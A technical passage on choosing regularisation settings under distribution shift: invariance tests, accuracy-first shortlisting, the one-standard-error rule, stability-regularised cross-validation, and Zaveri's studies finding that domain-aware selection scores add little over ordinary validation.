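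Zheng and Makar set the significance level at 0.001 because they test many candidates. With only 100 shuffles, however, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so the test can never discard a candidate at that level. Such a low level is also questionable because it makes the test more likely to keep a network that uses the shortcut, which is probably a worse mistake here than wrongly discarding a candidate.

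Fairness research has had the same problem with small validation sets. *OmniFair* (2021) used records of criminal defendants and limited the difference in positive prediction rates between two groups to 0.03. The difference on test data exceeded this limit when the validation set was too small, but settled close to it with more validation data.

### Performance first, then invariance

The procedure in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints* (Donini et al., 2018) keeps the candidates whose accuracy is close to the best, then picks the fairest of them. An analyst concerned with robustness can do the same using the MMD instead of the fairness measure.

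The two orders swap the objective and the constraint. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the standard problem as minimising a model's expected loss while keeping its unfairness below a limit ε. Testing invariance first has this form, with the limit placed on the MMD. Starting with accuracy minimises unfairness, or the MMD, while limiting the loss of accuracy. This order always leaves at least one candidate, whereas a test of invariance can reject them all.

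The result depends heavily on how much accuracy the analyst is willing to give up. Applied to the five candidates in the earlier table, the procedure gives these choices:

| Candidates kept | λ with the lowest MMD |
|---|---|
| Within 1 point of the best source accuracy | 10⁴ |
| Within 2 points of the best source accuracy | 10⁵ |
| Within 5 points of the best source accuracy | 10⁶ |
| Within 1 point of the best balanced accuracy | 10⁶ |

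With a tolerance of one point, the shortlist contains only networks that rely heavily on the background, so the second step cannot choose a robust one. Weighting the accuracies before making the shortlist solves this problem. The network chosen in the last row is one point less accurate than the network at 10⁵ on balanced images, but 1.4 points more accurate (82.6% compared with 81.2%) on a target that reverses the source proportions.

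### The one-standard-error rule

A widely used rule for shrinkage penalties also starts with accuracy, but its second criterion is simplicity:

1. Find the λ with the lowest cross-validation error.
2. Compute the standard error of that lowest error across the folds.
3. Choose the largest λ whose error is no more than one standard error above the lowest.

The one-standard-error rule chooses the simplest model whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest, because differences that small may well be noise. By design, it chooses a penalty at least as large as ordinary validation would.

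This rule can help or hurt under a shift, depending on the target. In the two-target example from the first section, the source errors were 8%, 6% and 7% at penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If the standard error is 1.5 points, the rule picks 1 instead of 0.1, which raises the error from 18% to 25% on target A and lowers it from 18% to 15% on target B.

The rule can pick an extreme penalty when the error curve is flat. In the ridge example with two features, the best model's excess error on the source was only 0.004 below that of a model that always predicts zero. If the standard error was 0.004 or more, the rule would pick the largest penalty on the grid.

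Ordinary validation tends to choose too small a λ for an invariance penalty aimed at a recorded shortcut, so preferring larger values is often a useful correction. For a ridge penalty that favours a shortcut, Bombari and Mondelli's results suggest the opposite rule, choosing the smallest λ within one standard error.

An analyst can also combine accuracy with a second criterion in a single score, without a cut-off. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2026) adds a measure of instability to the cross-validation error. For each fold, they train the model without that fold and average the absolute changes in the losses. The instability is the largest of these averages. A further round of cross-validation sets the weight given to instability.

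On 13 datasets, the method lowered test error by an average of 4% for ridge regression with a limited number of features and 2% for decision trees. It made no difference for XGBoost, which combines many trees and is probably already more stable. These experiments tested whether the method helps with unlucky selection, not whether it is robust to changed data.

The motivating example shows that ordinary validation can choose poor settings even without a distribution shift. With 10 examples and 50 features, leave-one-out cross-validation chose the weakest of 20 ridge penalties and a limit of ten features. The test error was 16.4% above the lowest among the candidates. If the ridge penalty contributed to this excess error, it was too weak.

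### Zaveri's preliminary study

Zaveri tested whether scores from held-out domains lead to better choices on new targets, without using any auxiliary labels. The preliminary study used two datasets with four domains each. PACS has 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The other has 8,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, which a model has to classify as positive or negative. Each domain served as the target in turn, with the other three as sources.

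The study compared ordinary validation on pooled source data with a domain-aware score, which is the average of the mean and the minimum of the three held-out-domain accuracies. Two search methods each tried 100 configurations. Random search draws configurations independently, while particle swarm optimisation moves towards settings that have scored well. The table gives target accuracy, averaged over classes, targets and ten repetitions.

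| Dataset and search method | Ordinary validation | Domain-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, particle swarm | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| PACS, random search | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Reviews, particle swarm | 83.1% | 82.7% |
| Reviews, random search | 82.9% | 82.5% |

The domain-aware score did slightly worse in every row. With particle swarm search, the difference was −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). Only the reviews difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The largest loss, 1.1 points, was on electronics reviews.

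Particle swarm optimisation found configurations with higher domain-aware scores than random search, but selecting by that score still did not give better target performance than ordinary validation, so poor searching does not explain the result. The domain-aware score also had the advantage of more computing time, because it used three training runs per configuration instead of one.

After seeing these results, Zaveri tried giving the lowest accuracy half as much weight. The estimate for PACS rose to 0.31 points above ordinary validation, but this version did better in only four of ten repetitions, and most of the gain came from sketches. On the reviews, it was 0.41 points worse than ordinary validation.

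### Shortlisting by accuracy and reranking by held-out domains

Zaveri's main study tested a two-step rule that starts with accuracy. To keep the test fair, Zaveri developed the rule on two image datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, and fixed it before training or testing any model on two others, TerraIncognita and SVIRO. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and SVIRO contains computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models.

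For each target, the candidates were the same 64 configurations of weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and three optimiser settings. The rule works as follows:

1. Rank the 64 configurations by accuracy on pooled source validation data, averaged over three training runs, and keep the top 16.
2. Measure the held-out-domain accuracy of each of the 16 on every source domain.
3. Subtract the standard deviation of these accuracies from their mean, and average the result over three training runs. The configuration with the highest value wins.

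Zaveri then used all the source data to retrain the winner and the configuration chosen by ordinary validation, five times each, and compared their target accuracy. The table gives the winner's accuracy minus that of the configuration chosen by ordinary validation, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Wins | Losses | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 2 | 2 | +0.444 | +2.725 | −0.658 |
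| SVIRO | 3 | 7 | −0.251 | +2.553 | −4.272 |
| Both, weighted equally | 5 | 9 | +0.097 | | |

The 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the rule may help a little or do some harm. The sign of the average change depends on how the changes are averaged. If each of the 14 targets counts equally, the average is about −0.05 points.

As intended, all 14 of the rule's choices scored better on held-out source domains than the configuration chosen by ordinary validation, but only five had higher target accuracy. Consistency across the source domains was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the target. One possible reason is that the source domains differ from one another in other ways than they differ from the target. Another is that models scored on a held-out domain are trained on fewer domains than the final model.

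There was also little accuracy to gain over ordinary validation. On the eight development targets, for which Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations, the configuration that ordinary validation chose was on average 0.94 points below the best. The median configuration was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below the best, so ordinary validation had already avoided the poor ones. Random variation in training was about as large as the possible gain. When the same configuration was retrained, the standard deviation of its target accuracy was typically 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO.

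These results do not directly test the procedure of Makar and colleagues. Zaveri's candidates had no invariance penalty and no recorded shortcut, so the second step could not check for reliance on a particular feature. Because six settings varied together, the study also cannot show whether ordinary validation chose too much or too little weight decay. It covers one kind of network, trained briefly. Within those limits, it shows that a plausible second criterion may add nothing to ordinary validation, even when it requires many more training runs for selection (7,584 instead of 2,688 in this study).

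When Zaveri limited the shortlist to the top eight configurations by ordinary validation, the rule did 0.37 points worse than ordinary validation across all four datasets. The shorter shortlist had looked promising because the original rule won five times and lost three when it chose a configuration ranked second to eighth, and lost all six times when it chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth. But a rule limited to the top eight makes different choices, so those results didn't show how it would perform.

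Zaveri compared nine variants of the rule this way, including the original. Their average changes ranged from −0.47 to +0.09 points, and every 95% interval included zero. Finally, Zaveri chose the rule that performed best on three of the datasets and applied it to the fourth, repeating this for each dataset. The chosen rules averaged 0.43 points worse than ordinary validation.
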